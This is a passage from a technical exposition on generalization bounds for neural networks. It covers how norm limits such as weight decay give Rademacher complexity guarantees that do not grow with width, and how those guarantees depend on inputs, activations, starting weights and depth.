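Each layer therefore at most doubles the complexity. After d − 1 steps, only linear predictors are left, and their complexity is at most B/√m. Multiplying by P gives the theorem.

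Apart from its factor of 2^{d−1}, the bound can be improved by at most a constant factor of √2. The class contains P·σ(u·x) for every u of length 1, since the remaining layers can consist of one neuron each. Let the m inputs be perpendicular with length B, and suppose that k of the random signs agree, where k is at least m/2. If u points in the direction of the sum of those k inputs, the outputs total PB√k, so the complexity is at least PB/√(2m) at any depth.

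### A second route through the path norm

The guarantee's independence of width follows almost immediately from how Nakhleh and Nowak define their classes of functions. They start with linear functions whose weight vectors have length at most 1 and whose offsets lie between −1 and 1. For each additional layer, they apply the ReLU to every function in the class, form all weighted sums in which the absolute weights add up to at most 1, and include the limits of such sums. The sums can have any number of terms, and therefore any number of neurons.

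As with the convex hull of the weight decay class, weighted sums do not raise the Rademacher complexity, and each ReLU step at most doubles it. After d − 1 steps, the bound is 2^{d−1} (B + 1)/√m for functions with a path norm of at most 1, where the extra 1 accounts for the offsets. Since the path norm is at most (S/d)^{d/2}, this again gives the guarantee for weight decay, with slightly worse constants. The proof uses Frobenius norms only to bound the path norm.

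### How far the limit can be loosened

Weight decay is one member of a family for which Neyshabur and colleagues prove the theorem all at once. Take the l_p norm of each neuron's incoming weights, which is the p-th root of the sum of their absolute values raised to the power p. Then take the l_q norm of the resulting H numbers. Setting p = q = 2 gives the Frobenius norm. Setting p = q in general gives an overall l_p norm of the layer, and q = ∞ picks out the largest number, which amounts to a separate limit on each neuron. If P now stands for the product of these norms over the layers, each additional layer multiplies the complexity by at most

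2 · H^{max(0, 1 − 1/p − 1/q)}.

The width drops out when 1/p + 1/q is at least 1.

The guarantee does not grow with width because of how the budget and the benefit add up across neurons. When the output weights w have l_p norm at most 1, the largest value of w·v is the l_{p*} norm of v, where 1/p + 1/p* = 1. For p = 2, p* is 2, and for p = 4 it is 4/3. Let r_j be the l_p norm of neuron j's incoming weights. The budget requires Σ_j r_j^q ≤ 1, while the benefit is (Σ_j r_j^{p*} A_j^{p*})^{1/p*}.

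If q is at most p*, then r_j^{p*} is at most r_j^q because r_j is at most 1. The coefficients again add up to at most 1, and the worst case puts the whole budget on one neuron. If q is larger than p*, spreading the budget over all H neurons gives a larger sum. With r_j = H^{−1/q} for every neuron, the coefficients add up to H^{1 − p*/q}, which grows with H. Raising this to the power 1/p* gives the factor H^{1/p* − 1/q} in the theorem.

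| Limit on the weights | 1/p + 1/q | Width factor per added layer |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of absolute values of the whole layer (overall l1) | 2 | none |
| Sum of absolute values at each neuron | 1 | none |
| Sum of squares of the whole layer (weight decay) | 1 | none |
| Sum of cubes of absolute values of the whole layer (overall l3) | 2/3 | H^{1/3} |
| Sum of fourth powers of the whole layer (overall l4) | 1/2 | H^{1/2} |
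| Sum of squares at each neuron | 1/2 | H^{1/2} |

Weight decay (p = 2) is thus the loosest overall l_p limit that gives a bound that does not grow with width. With p = 2.1 and 10,000 neurons per layer, the width factor is already 1.55 per layer. Golowich and colleagues found the same threshold for Schatten norms, which are l_p norms of a matrix's singular values. For p above 2, which includes the spectral norm, they constructed cases in which the complexity grows with width H as H^{1/2 − 1/p}.

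Limits on the same side of the threshold still differ in the networks they favor. Suppose a hidden neuron with incoming weights of length 1 feeds two neurons in the next layer through weights of 1 each. After rescaling, the shared neuron and its outgoing weights contribute 2√2 = 2.83 to S. Two separate copies, one for each later neuron, would contribute 4, so weight decay favors sharing. Under a limit on each neuron's absolute values, the second copy adds nothing to the norm. Neyshabur and colleagues show that under per-neuron limits, every function can be computed with an equally small norm by a tree, in which each hidden neuron feeds only one other. They regard this as a weakness, since deep networks are supposed to benefit from reusing features.

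*Understanding Weight Normalized Deep Neural Networks with Rectified Linear Units* (Xu and Wang, 2018) shows that the threshold also holds with offsets in the hidden layers, but only if every layer has its own limit. A limit on the product of the norms is not enough. For example, take the function 1 − σ(1 − x) − σ(−x − 1), divide the first layer, including its offsets, by 100, and multiply the second layer, including its offset, by 100. The product of the norms stays the same, but the network now outputs the old function plus 99. Larger factors make the output arbitrarily large, and the complexity of the class is infinite. A limit on S that counts the offsets excludes this, because an offset of 100 alone adds 10,000 to S.

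### Copying neurons and averaging them

The width factors in the table come from an upper bound, and a simple construction shows that this bound is not loose. If we replace each neuron in a hidden layer with H identical copies and divide the outgoing weights by H, the next layer receives the same values, so the function does not change. We can then compare the norms of the two layers before and after copying to see whether copying reduces them overall.

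Take a single hidden neuron whose incoming weights have norm 1 and whose outgoing weight is 1, and make 10,000 copies.

- Under weight decay, the squares of the incoming weights add up to 10,000, so the first norm rises from 1 to 100. The outgoing weights are 0.0001 each, and their squares add up to 10,000 × 0.00000001 = 0.0001, so the second norm falls from 1 to 0.01. The product is still 1.
- With fourth powers, the first norm rises only to 10,000^{1/4} = 10. The second falls to 10,000^{1/4}/10,000 = 0.001. The product is 0.01.

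With p = 2, the increase in the norm product from copying exactly cancels the decrease from averaging. With p = 4, ten thousand copies lower the norm product a hundredfold without changing the function, and a hundred million copies lower it ten-thousandfold. Any function that some ReLU network computes can therefore be represented with a norm product arbitrarily close to zero, provided the network is wide enough. The class then contains all ReLU functions however strict the limit on the norm product, so its capacity is infinite.

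In deeper networks, the reduction occurs once per hidden layer. If every neuron in each of the d − 1 hidden layers gets c copies, the norm product shrinks by a factor of c^{(d−1)(1 − 1/p − 1/q)}. The upper bound contains the same power of the width, so the theorem gives the correct dependence on width up to the factors of 2.

Neyshabur and colleagues state the failure for networks with three or more layers. Their construction copies the output unit of a two-layer network, passes each copy through a ReLU and averages the copies in a third layer. As printed, the construction sets negative outputs to zero. Adding a second group of copies with reversed signs fixes this but loses a constant factor. Copying the hidden neurons instead shows that the failure already occurs with two layers, even with a limit on the sum of each neuron's squared weights.

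This seems to conflict with the older width-independent guarantee for that limit in two-layer networks, which comes from Cho and Saul's work on a kernel, a fixed measure of similarity between inputs. There the hidden layer contains every neuron whose incoming weights have length 1, in fixed proportions, and the output weights are measured relative to those proportions. In a network of width H, this amounts to dividing the output by √H, which cancels the gain from copying a neuron. Without that division, H identical neurons, each with incoming weights of length 1 and an outgoing weight of 1/√H, satisfy the same limits as one such neuron with an outgoing weight of 1 but produce an output √H times as large.

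Vardi, Shamir and Srebro (2022), in *The Sample Complexity of One-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks*, show that even when the spectral norm of the hidden layer's weight matrix is limited, the number of points two-layer networks can shatter at a fixed margin grows in proportion to the width, if the inputs have enough coordinates. No row of a matrix is longer than its spectral norm, so the same growth occurs when only the sum of each neuron's squared weights is limited.

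Doron-Arad, Mehalel and Mossel (2026), in *Online Realizable Regression and Applications for ReLU Networks*, found the same dependence without random samples. An adversary chooses the order of the inputs, and a learner predicts a number for each one before seeing the right answer. The answers come from an unknown two-layer network with H hidden neurons. Each input and each neuron's incoming weight vector has length at most 1, and the outgoing weights lie between −1 and 1. Some learner keeps the total squared error below about H² times logarithmic factors in D, however long the sequence is. No learner can guarantee less than a constant times H² log(D/H²) when D is much larger than H².

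For depth d, both figures grow as H^d. This factor is the square of the norm product P, which the limits allow to grow with width. At depth 2, they allow each of the two layers a Frobenius norm of √H, so P can reach H.

### Labelling every sign vector

To prove their lower bound, Neyshabur and colleagues consider the 2^D points whose coordinates are all +1 or −1, and examine how small the norms can be while the class still shatters these points at margin 1. They give each point its own hidden neuron, which is active on that point and no other, and set the neuron's outgoing weight to the point's target label, +1 or −1.

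To be active on only one point, a neuron needs an offset, which the printed proof omits. If the weights are the coordinates of that point, the weighted sum is D there and at most D − 2 on every other point. An offset of −(D − 1) changes these values to 1 and at most −1, and the ReLU sets the negative values to zero. Without offsets, no choice of weights lets a two-layer network fit every labelling of the points when D is 3 or more. Since σ(z) − σ(−z) = z, the difference f(x) − f(−x) is a linear function of x. To fit the labelling x_1 x_2 x_3, this function would need to have the same sign as x_1 x_2 x_3 on every point, and no linear function does.

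With offsets, the squares of each neuron's incoming weights add up to D + (D − 1)², which is at most D². The hidden layer has m = 2^D such neurons, so its Frobenius norm is at most D√m. The output layer has norm √m, so the norm product P is at most mD = m log₂ m. For D = 10, the network can label 1,024 points in any way with P of about 9,770.

The upper bound also limits how many points a class can shatter. If the class can give every labelling of m points a margin of 1, its Rademacher complexity on those points is at least 1, so m is at most 4^{d−1} P²B². With a limit of P, the largest number of points the class can shatter with this margin therefore lies between roughly P/log P and a multiple of P²B². Neyshabur and colleagues expect that the exponent 2 can be lowered for classification with a margin, but only by a method that does not use the Rademacher complexity of the network's raw outputs.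 They also note that their theorem gives the same bound for an overall l1 limit as for an l1 limit on each neuron, though the class with the overall limit should be smaller.

On the 1,024 points, the same network has a norm product of 288 when measured with fourth powers. Making 10,000 copies of every hidden neuron lowers it to 2.9, and 100 million copies lower it to 0.029, while the network still produces every labelling with margin 1. The same holds for every D, so under an overall l4 limit a wide enough network can fit any labels on arbitrarily many points, and no number of examples gives a guarantee that covers all widths. Measured with squares, as in weight decay, the norm product stays at 9,770 however many copies there are.

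## What must be assumed about the inputs, the activation and the starting weights?

The bound 2^{d−1} PB/√m does not depend on width, but it depends on B, the greatest length of an input. Limiting the weights has no effect unless the inputs are also limited, because multiplying every input by 1,000 and dividing the first layer's weights by 1,000 leaves the outputs unchanged and makes P 1,000 times smaller. Magen and Shamir (2023), in *Initialization-Dependent Sample Complexity of Linear Predictors and Neural Networks*, note that even a linear predictor followed by a fixed function f needs bounded inputs. It also needs f to be Lipschitz, meaning that for some constant L, moving the input of f by a distance t never moves the output by more than Lt. Otherwise a steep f could undo any limit on the weights.

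### How long the inputs are

The longest input need not set the bound. The proof for linear predictors gives (M/m)√(‖x_1‖² + … + ‖x_m‖²), and the steps that add layers keep the sample fixed. Neyshabur and colleagues accordingly state their theorem in terms of the complexity of linear predictors on the same sample. For weight decay this gives

complexity on the sample ≤ 2^{d−1} · (P/√m) · √((‖x_1‖² + … + ‖x_m‖²)/m),

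where the last factor is the root mean square length of the inputs. Suppose that 9,999 inputs have length 1 and one has length 100. Then B is 100, but the root mean square length is only 1.41. Mohri's form of the margin inequality uses the complexity on the observed sample, and its proof applies McDiarmid's inequality only to the ramp loss, which stays between 0 and 1 for any input. With this version, the unseen inputs can have any length.

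Inputs with many coordinates tend to be long, so the bound can still depend on the input dimension through B. A color image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 coordinates. If each has an absolute value of about 1, the image has length √3,072, or about 55. The complexity is proportional to B/√m, so inputs of this length need B² = 3,072 times as many examples as inputs of length 1 to reach the same complexity. For a linear predictor with M = 1 and a margin of 1, the complexity term in the margin inequality is 0.02 with 10,000 inputs of length 1. With 10,000 inputs of length 55 it is 1.11, which makes the bound vacuous, and reducing it to 0.02 takes about 31 million examples.

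Dividing every image by 55 does not by itself improve the bound, because the first layer then needs weights 55 times as large to produce the same outputs. The bound depends on PB/γ, which depends on how much of the input's length is related to the label. Suppose each coordinate is +1 or −1 and the label equals the first coordinate. A weight of 1 on that coordinate gives a margin of 1, so MB/γ is 55. If instead all 3,072 coordinates equal the label, a weight vector of length 1 with equal entries gives a margin of 55, so MB/γ is 1. A higher input dimension therefore increases the number of examples the bound requires when most coordinates are irrelevant.

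An overall l1 limit, on the sum of absolute weights, handles irrelevant coordinates much better. In general, Neyshabur and colleagues measure the inputs by the norm dual to the one on the weights, which for an l_p limit is the l_{p*} norm from the last section. The l2 norm is its own dual. The dual of the l1 norm is the largest absolute coordinate, which for the images above is about 1 rather than 55. The dimension then enters only through the factor √(4 ln(2D)), which is 5.9 for D = 3,072. The same formula gives √2 × 55 = 78 for l2. (Sharper constants for linear predictors reduce both numbers by √2, to 4.2 and 55, so their ratio stays at 13.)

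The logarithm comes from taking a maximum over the D input coordinates. Under an l1 limit, the linear predictor that best matches the random signs puts all its weight on the coordinate j whose sum ξ_1 x_1[j] + … + ξ_m x_m[j] is largest in absolute value. Each sum typically has size √m. By a lemma of Massart, the largest of the D sums, counting both signs, averages at most √(2 ln(2D)) times √m.

However, the l1 budget is stricter. The sum of a matrix's absolute entries is never smaller than its Frobenius norm and can be far larger. A first layer with 1,000 neurons, 3,072 inputs and equal weights has an l1 norm 1,753 times its Frobenius norm, which far outweighs the 13-fold advantage. In the two examples above, when one coordinate carries the label, the l1 bound is 4.2 and the l2 bound is 55. When every coordinate carries it, the weight vector has an l1 norm of 55, and the l1 bound is 4.2 while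 the l2 bound is 1.

### When the number of coordinates is fixed

Neither bound improves when D is small, although a small D limits what a class can do. Vardi and colleagues compare the two measures of richness for linear predictors. The fat-shattering dimension is, up to a constant factor, the smaller of D and (MB/γ)², whereas the Rademacher complexity stays at about MB/√m. With a single coordinate and all inputs equal to B, for instance, the Rademacher complexity is still about 0.8 MB/√m. The difference arises because the Rademacher complexity grows with the size of the outputs, while a bounded loss such as the ramp loss stays constant however far an output lies beyond the margin.

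For networks with one hidden layer, Vardi and colleagues prove a limit on how much a small D can help. Under Frobenius limits on both layers, such networks can shatter, up to logarithmic factors, at least

min(HD, (PB/γ)√D)

points, provided this number exceeds a constant multiple of D. The proof uses a ReLU with an offset that all neurons share, and it carries over to the plain ReLU once D exceeds some logarithmic factors. The term HD is about the number of weights, and no network of this kind can shatter many more points than that. For wide networks the other term decides.

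If PB/γ = 100, the width-independent guarantee allows about 10,000 shattered points, ignoring constants and logarithms. The lower limit is 1,000 points for D = 100, 2,800 for D = 784 and 10,000 for D = 10,000. The condition on D must fail for larger D, because the lower limit would otherwise exceed the upper one. So for images of 784 pixels, the true number could lie anywhere between roughly 2,800 and 10,000. Vardi and colleagues had no upper bound that uses a small D without also using the width, and they left open which of the two limits is correct.

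Some lower bounds grow with the dimension and so appear to contradict the theorem. Daniely and Granot (2019), in *Generalization Bounds for Neural Networks via Approximate Description Length*, study networks with D neurons in each hidden layer and inputs whose D coordinates lie between −1 and 1. Every layer has a spectral norm below some constant and a Frobenius norm of at most R. They show that, at any fixed depth, about DR²/ε² examples are necessary and sufficient to learn to within an error of ε, up to logarithmic factors.

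These inputs can have length √D, so B² = D. At depth 2 the output layer is a single row, whose Frobenius norm equals its spectral norm, so P is at most a constant times R. The number of examples is then P²B²/ε² up to constants, matching the width-independent theorem. In the extreme case R² is about D, and the class can shatter about D² points. Vardi and colleagues point out that D is both the width and the squared input length here, so the result cannot separate their effects. If the inputs have length 1 instead, the theorem gives about R²/ε² examples at every width.

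### Activations other than the ReLU

The proof in the last section uses the positive homogeneity of the ReLU twice, to rescale the layers and to separate the length of a neuron's weights from its agreement with the random signs. Many activations do not allow these steps, and for them a single neuron with the whole budget need not be the worst case.

An example with the activation tanh, an S-shaped function with values between −1 and 1, shows what changes. Suppose the input is the number 1, the hidden layer has norm 10 and the output layer has norm 1.

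- One neuron with weight 10 outputs tanh(10), which is almost exactly 1.
- A hundred neurons with weight 1 and outgoing weights of 0.1 give 100 × 0.1 × tanh(1) = 7.6.
- Ten thousand neurons with weight 0.1 and outgoing weights of 0.01 give 9.97.

Spreading the budget across more units now increases the output, so width matters, but the output never exceeds 10. The slope of tanh is at most 1 and tanh(0) = 0, so no output can exceed PB. This limit alone doesn't bound the Rademacher complexity, since a class with bounded outputs could still match every pattern of signs.

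Vardi and colleagues supply the missing proof for one hidden layer. Let σ be any function that acts on each neuron separately, with Lipschitz constant L and σ(0) = 0. Then the complexity is at most a constant times

LPB √(1 + (log m)³)/√m,

at any width and any input dimension. For m = 60,000 the square root over the logarithm is about 36, where the ReLU bound has a factor of 2. The price of generality is therefore high in numbers, though it does not depend on the size of the network.

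The condition σ(0) = 0 excludes the usual sigmoid, which equals 1/2 at zero. A network of H hidden sigmoid neurons with incoming weights of 0 and outgoing weights of 1/√H has squared weights that sum to 1, yet it outputs √H/2 on every input. Vardi and colleagues subtract σ(0) from the activation and treat the resulting constant term as an offset on the output, which must be bounded separately.

Magen and Shamir extended the result to deeper networks. Their bound contains the Frobenius norms of all the layers, the spectral norms of all but the last two (with limits of at least 1), a factor of d, and a factor of (log m)^{3/2} for each hidden layer. Since no spectral norm exceeds √S, a limit on S alone keeps the bound finite at every depth and width. At depth 3 with 60,000 examples, the logarithmic factors multiply to about 1,300, while the corresponding factor in the ReLU bound is 2^{d−1} =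 4.

### Smooth relatives of the ReLU

Many modern networks replace the ReLU with smooth functions such as GELU and SiLU (also called Swish), for which a comparison with the ReLU gives much smaller factors. Nakhleh and Nowak define, for each activation, a norm on functions that generalizes the smallest path norm. They replace σ(z) with σ(sz)/s for every positive s, so a neuron with large incoming weights has a correspondingly large norm. This replacement leaves the ReLU unchanged.

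A function whose GELU norm is 1 then has a ReLU norm of at most a constant times 1.516^d. In the other direction the factor is 1, because GELU(sz)/s approaches the ReLU as s grows. The table shows how the factor grows with depth for several activations, omitting constants.

| Activation | Growth with depth d | At d = 3 | At d = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELU (with parameter at most 1), CELU, centered softplus | d | 3 | 10 |
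| SiLU (Swish) | 1.400^d | 2.7 | 29 |
| Mish | 1.403^d | 2.8 | 30 |
| GELU | 1.516^d | 3.5 | 64 |
| Absolute value | 2^d | 8 | 1,024 |
| SELU | 2.466^d | 15 | 8,300 |

Each base measures how much the activation's slope changes in total. A smooth function that is flat far to the left is a weighted sum of shifted ReLUs, max(0, z − t), where the weight at t is the rate of change of the slope at t. The slope of GELU falls from 0 to −0.129, rises to 1.129 and then settles at 1, so its total change is 0.129 + 1.258 + 0.129 = 1.516. Each layer can contribute another factor of this size. The slope of the softplus only rises from 0 to 1, so its total change is 1. The shifts t still add something at each layer, which explains the growth in proportion to d.

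The comparison also applies to weight decay. Nakhleh and Nowak show that, for all these activations, a function's norm is at most the path norm of any network that computes it. The earlier bound of (S/d)^{d/2} on the path norm depends only on the weights, so it holds for any activation. Limiting S therefore gives GELU networks of any width the ReLU guarantee, with an extra factor that grows as 1.516^d. Nakhleh and Nowak do not compare tanh with the ReLU, but they cover it with a separate bound. That bound adds terms logarithmic in m and D and still does not depend on the width.

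### When the activation mixes neurons

All these results require σ to act on each neuron separately. Some operations in real networks do not, such as taking the maximum over a group of neurons. Magen and Shamir consider functions f(Wx), where f is any fixed Lipschitz function of the whole vector Wx, the matrix W has Frobenius norm at most M and the inputs have length at most 1. With L = 1, the number of examples that make the Rademacher complexity at most ε is finite for every network size, but it can be as large as

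(M/ε)^{cM²/ε²},

for some constant c. A linear predictor needs about M²/ε². For M = 2 and ε = 0.5 that is 16 examples, while the expression above, with c = 1, is 4^16, or about 4.3 billion.

The upper bound holds even if the learner may choose f as well as W. The proof starts from the singular values of W. Their squares add up to at most M², so at most M²/ε² singular values can exceed ε, and dropping the rest changes Wx by at most ε. In the example, f in effect depends on only 16 numbers, however wide the layer is. The exponent arises because a Lipschitz function of 16 numbers can still vary independently over a grid with exponentially many cells.

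A matching construction by Magen and Shamir shows that the exponential growth does occur. They draw m inputs at random, along with one matrix W for each of the 2^m ways to label them, and show that all the resulting vectors Wx can lie far apart. A single Lipschitz function f can then give each vector the value its labelling requires. The class therefore shatters exp(cM²/ε²) points at margin ε, for another constant c, but the construction needs a layer whose width is also exponential in M²/ε².

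The construction follows Daniely and Granot's *On the Sample Complexity of Two-Layer Networks* (2022). With inputs of length 1, a hidden layer of Frobenius norm √(2D) and an output layer of norm 1, they found an activation with Lipschitz constant 32 for which the class shatters a number of points proportional to the width H. This holds for every H from D up to about e^D. If the activation acted neuron by neuron, about D examples would be enough under the same limits. The growth with width does not contradict Magen and Shamir's upper bound, because that bound is exponential in the squared Frobenius norm, which is 2D here.

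Magen and Shamir also apply their upper bound to deep networks by treating everything after the first layer as f. If the activations have Lipschitz constant 1 and send zero to zero, the Lipschitz constant of f is at most the product of the later layers' spectral norms. The bound depends on the Frobenius norm of the first layer and the spectral norms of the others, and not on width or depth. It covers activations that mix neurons, but it is exponential in the square of those norms.

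### Measuring from the starting weights

The guarantee for weight decay applies to the final weights, regardless of how training began. The starting point still matters in practice because training usually begins with random weights that already have a large sum of squares. In a hidden layer with H neurons and H inputs, standard methods draw each weight with a variance of about 1/H. The H² squares then add up to about H, so at width 1,000 the Frobenius norm starts at about 32. The spectral norm starts at about 2 at any large width. Daniely and Granot remarked in 2019 that when R² is about D, their bound of DR²/ε² becomes D²/ε², which is no better than counting weights.

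Training often moves the weights only a short distance. Daniely and Granot pointed to experiments in which the Frobenius norm of W − W_0, where W_0 is the starting matrix, was an order of magnitude smaller than that of W, so it makes sense to limit the distance from W_0 instead of the norm of W. Their 2019 bound also holds under this limit, for the sigmoid and for the smoothed ReLU ln(1 + e^z), with inputs of length up to √D.

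For linear predictors, centering the norm constraint at the starting weights w_0 instead of at zero does not change the bound. Let w = w_0 + v with ‖v‖ ≤ M. The term w_0·x_i is the same for every predictor in the class, so its sum weighted by the random signs has mean zero, and the bound is still MB/√m.

Magen and Shamir found that for general Lipschitz functions f(Wx), no number of examples is enough for all sizes of W if the starting matrix W_0 can be nonzero. For every m, they construct a W_0 with a small spectral norm and a 1-Lipschitz function f for which matrices within distance 1 of W_0 shatter m points of length 1. At a margin of 1/8, for example, the spectral norm of W_0 is 0.35. When W_0 = 0, an exponential number of examples is enough for all sizes.

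In this construction, the inputs have m + 1 coordinates and the layer has 2m neurons. Input x_i has 0.71 in coordinate i and 0.71 in the last coordinate. The starting matrix copies the first m coordinates, scaled down, to the first m neurons, so their outputs identify the input. Training changes only the weights from the last coordinate to the other m neurons. All inputs share that coordinate, so this second group of neurons produces the same pattern for every input, and the pattern can encode a complete list of m labels. The function f recovers i and the list from the two groups and returns the i-th label, scaled to the margin.

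For f to be Lipschitz, the patterns for different lists must stay apart. A ball of radius 1 in m dimensions has room for 2^m points at distance 1/2, so the norm of the change to the weights never has to exceed 1. The starting matrix has a Frobenius norm of 0.35√m, which is 35 for 10,000 points, so a limit on S would have excluded it.

This failure concerns guarantees that cover every function in the class at once, and learning can still succeed without them. If f is a loss function that is convex in Wx, with Lipschitz constant L, then stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights after each example, reaches an expected loss within ML/√m of that of the best matrix at distance at most M from W_0, at any width. With M = L = 1, the gap is at most 0.1 after a hundred examples. Magen and Shamir show that the class can still shatter any number of points when f is convex, although their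 construction then needs a number of neurons exponential in m.

### What neuron-by-neuron activations restore

For two-layer networks whose activation acts on each neuron separately, the distance from the start does control the complexity. Let M now be the limit on the hidden layer's distance from W_0, and let b be the limit on the norm of the output layer. In 2022, Daniely and Granot showed that, for any activation with Lipschitz constant L, about

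L²B²b²(M² + ‖W_0‖²)/ε²

examples are enough, where ‖W_0‖ is the spectral norm and logarithmic factors, including one in the width, are left out. Take a square starting matrix of width 1,000 as above and a distance of 3. Then M² + ‖W_0‖² is about 9 + 4 = 13. The squared Frobenius norm of the whole matrix is around 1,000, and it grows with width while the 13 does not.

The proof counts how many bits it takes to describe a function approximately. The description is random, but at every input it must be right on average and have limited variance. A class that needs n bits per function needs about n/ε² examples. Because the activation acts on each neuron separately, the neurons can be described independently, and neuron j needs a number of bits proportional to B² times its squared distance from its starting weights. The total then scales with B²M² instead of the number of neurons. If the activation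 mixes neurons, they can't be described independently in this way.

The term ‖W_0‖² is unavoidable. Even if the hidden layer stays at W_0, the output layer can still combine the entries of the vector W_0x, whose length may reach ‖W_0‖B. Magen and Shamir note that with the identity as activation, the class then contains all linear predictors of length up to b‖W_0‖. The starting weights of the output layer need no separate term. They form a single row, which has the same spectral and Frobenius norm, so one can add its length to b.

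Magen and Shamir removed the logarithm of the width from the bound for smooth activations, those whose slope is Lipschitz with some constant μ. Their bound depends on b, B, M, ‖W_0‖, L and μ, and on logarithms of some of these and of m, but not on H or D. GELU qualifies, with μ of about 0.8. The ReLU does not, because its slope jumps at zero. It can be approximated by a smooth function, but μ grows without limit as the approximation improves. For example, ln(1 + e^{kz})/k stays within 0.01 of the ReLU only if k is at least 69, which makes μ about 17. Magen and Shamir did not know whether smoothness is necessary.

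*Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks* (Lei and Xie, 2026) avoids the smoothness assumption by summing each neuron's distance from its starting weights, weighted by its outgoing weights. The bound covers only networks with one hidden layer and again contains a logarithm of the width. For deeper networks, Magen and Shamir's bound without smoothness requires W_0 = 0, and they left the extension to other starting weights open.

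## How does the guarantee change with depth?

Depth enters the bound 2^{d−1} PB/√m in two places. The factor 2^{d−1} comes from the proof, which introduces a factor of 2 for each ReLU layer. The norm product P comes from the network itself and has one factor per layer, so it can grow or shrink exponentially with depth. Later proofs have reduced 2^{d−1} to about √d, and in some cases to a constant, but P cannot be removed.

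A simple case suggests that 2^{d−1} is too large. A network with one neuron in each hidden layer, however many layers it has, computes a multiple of σ(u·x), where u has length 1 and the multiplier has size at most P. Two-layer networks can compute the same functions, so the complexity of the class of one-neuron-wide networks is at most 2PB/√m at every depth. Golowich and colleagues use a similar example to argue that a satisfactory analysis should give such networks a bound that does not depend on depth.

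### Peeling inside a logarithm

In the older proof, the complexity can double at each layer because a neuron can match either the random signs or their opposites. Golowich and colleagues kept this argument but applied it to an exponential of Z, where Z is the largest value of ξ_1 f(x_1) + … + ξ_m f(x_m) over the class. The complexity is the average of Z, divided by m.

1. For any positive number t, Jensen's inequality gives E Z ≤ (1/t) ln E e^{tZ}.
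2. Removing the output layer and moving the whole budget of the last hidden layer to its best neuron works as before, because the exponential is an increasing function.
3. The absolute value now costs e^{t|z|} ≤ e^{tz} + e^{−tz}. This again produces a factor of 2, but inside the logarithm. The contraction lemma then removes the ReLU at no further cost.
4. Repeating this for every layer leaves (1/t) ln(2^d E e^{tPV}), where V is the length of ξ_1 x_1 + … + ξ_m x_m. The factors of 2 contribute d ln 2/t, a sum over layers instead of a product.
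5. The average of V is at most B√m. Reversing one sign changes V by at most 2B, so V rarely strays far from its average, and the remaining term is at most PB√m + tP²B²m/2.
6. A large t makes the layers cheap and the fluctuations of V expensive. The best choice is t = √(2d ln 2)/(PB√m).

Dividing by m gives

R_m ≤ (√(2d ln 2) + 1) · PB/√m.

For P = B = 1, ten layers and 10,000 examples, t is 0.037. The bound on Z is 472, of which the layers contribute 186, the fluctuations 186 and the average length 100. The complexity is therefore at most 0.047, whereas the older bound for the same class is 5.12.

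| Depth d | 2^{d−1} | √(2d ln 2) + 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2.7 |
| 3 | 4 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 16 | 3.6 |
| 10 | 512 | 4.7 |
| 20 | 524,288 | 6.3 |
| 100 | 6 × 10^29 | 12.8 |

At depth 2 the older factor is slightly better. (The proof needs only d − 1 peeling steps, so d − 1 could replace d, and the factor at depth 1 would then be 1, as it is for linear predictors.) For the depth-3 network with S = 12 and 60,000 examples, the bound on the complexity falls from 0.13 to 0.10.

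A function that grows faster than the exponential would reduce the contribution of 2^d even further after inversion, but Golowich and colleagues point out that its average over the random signs is hard to control. The argument also works for other limits on the weights. If each layer has a limit on the sum of the absolute incoming weights of any neuron, the factor becomes 2√(d + 1 + ln D), where P is the product of those limits and B is the largest absolute input coordinate. This version needs only an activation with Lipschitz constant 1 and σ(0) = 0.

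Nakhleh and Nowak adapted the proof to smooth activations similar to the ReLU. For functions of limited path norm, their bound grows roughly as √d, apart from logarithms, if the activation's slope never exceeds 1. GELU's slope reaches 1.129, which multiplies the bound by 1.129^{d−1}, or about 3 at depth 10. The comparison with the ReLU in the last section gave a factor of 64 at that depth. Since the path norm is at most (S/d)^{d/2}, the smaller factor also applies to weight decay.

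### When layers are far from rank one

Step 5 measures the fluctuations only at the input, after all the peeling. Sellke (2023), in *On Size-Independent Sample Complexity of ReLU Networks*, pauses at intermediate layers and measures them there too. The output of layer k has length at most B times the product of the first k spectral norms, whereas the peeling argument scales everything by the product of the first k Frobenius norms. Relative to that scale, the fluctuations after k layers shrink by

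R(k) = (product of the first k spectral norms) / (product of the first k Frobenius norms), with R(0) = 1.

(The norms here are limits fixed in advance for each layer.) Smaller fluctuations allow a larger t for the next stretch of layers, which makes those layers cheaper. The result is

R_m ≤ 15 · (PB/√m) · √(R(0) + R(1) + … + R(d−1)).

If every layer's spectral norm is half its Frobenius norm, as when each layer has exactly four nonzero singular values, all equal, the sum is 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …. This stays below 2 at any depth, so the factor stays below 15√2, or about 21. If every layer has rank one, the two norms are equal, the sum is d, and the factor is 15√d.

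The order of the layers matters because R is a running product that starts at the input. In a network of depth 20 where one layer has ratio 1/10 and the others have rank one, the sum is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9 if that layer comes first, and 19 + 0.1 = 19.1 if it comes just before the output layer.

The constant 15 cancels this advantage at ordinary depths, since √(2d ln 2) + 1 does not reach 15 until depth 142. Most of the constant comes from loose estimates in a very short proof. If we use the estimate from step 5 in Sellke's argument and peel two layers at a time, the factor for a ratio of 1/2 is at most 1 + √(2 ln 2) · √2 · (1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + …), or about 3.2, at any depth. This is smaller than √(2d ln 2) + 1 from depth 4 onwards.

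However, this refinement does not improve the guarantee for the class that weight decay defines. A limit on S does not limit the spectral norms separately, so it allows every layer to have rank one, and the factor is again of order √d. Weight decay on deep networks even favors low rank, as the results on representation costs showed. The theorem is useful for a trained network whose matrices turn out to be spread over many directions, once the guarantee covers a grid of possible limits, as described for linear predictors.

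It is unclear whether the √d factor is necessary for the weight decay class. The one-neuron networks from the earlier lower bound show only that the complexity can reach PB/√(2m), which has no depth factor.

### A bound without depth

Golowich and colleagues also removed depth from the bound, under an extra condition. Suppose a network has no activations and its weight matrices are all diagonal with Frobenius norm 1. If every layer divides its norm evenly between two coordinates, each entry is 0.71, and after 20 layers the signal has shrunk to a thousandth of its original size. For a signal to keep nearly all its size through many such layers, every layer must put nearly all its weight on one coordinate, which makes its matrix nearly rank one.

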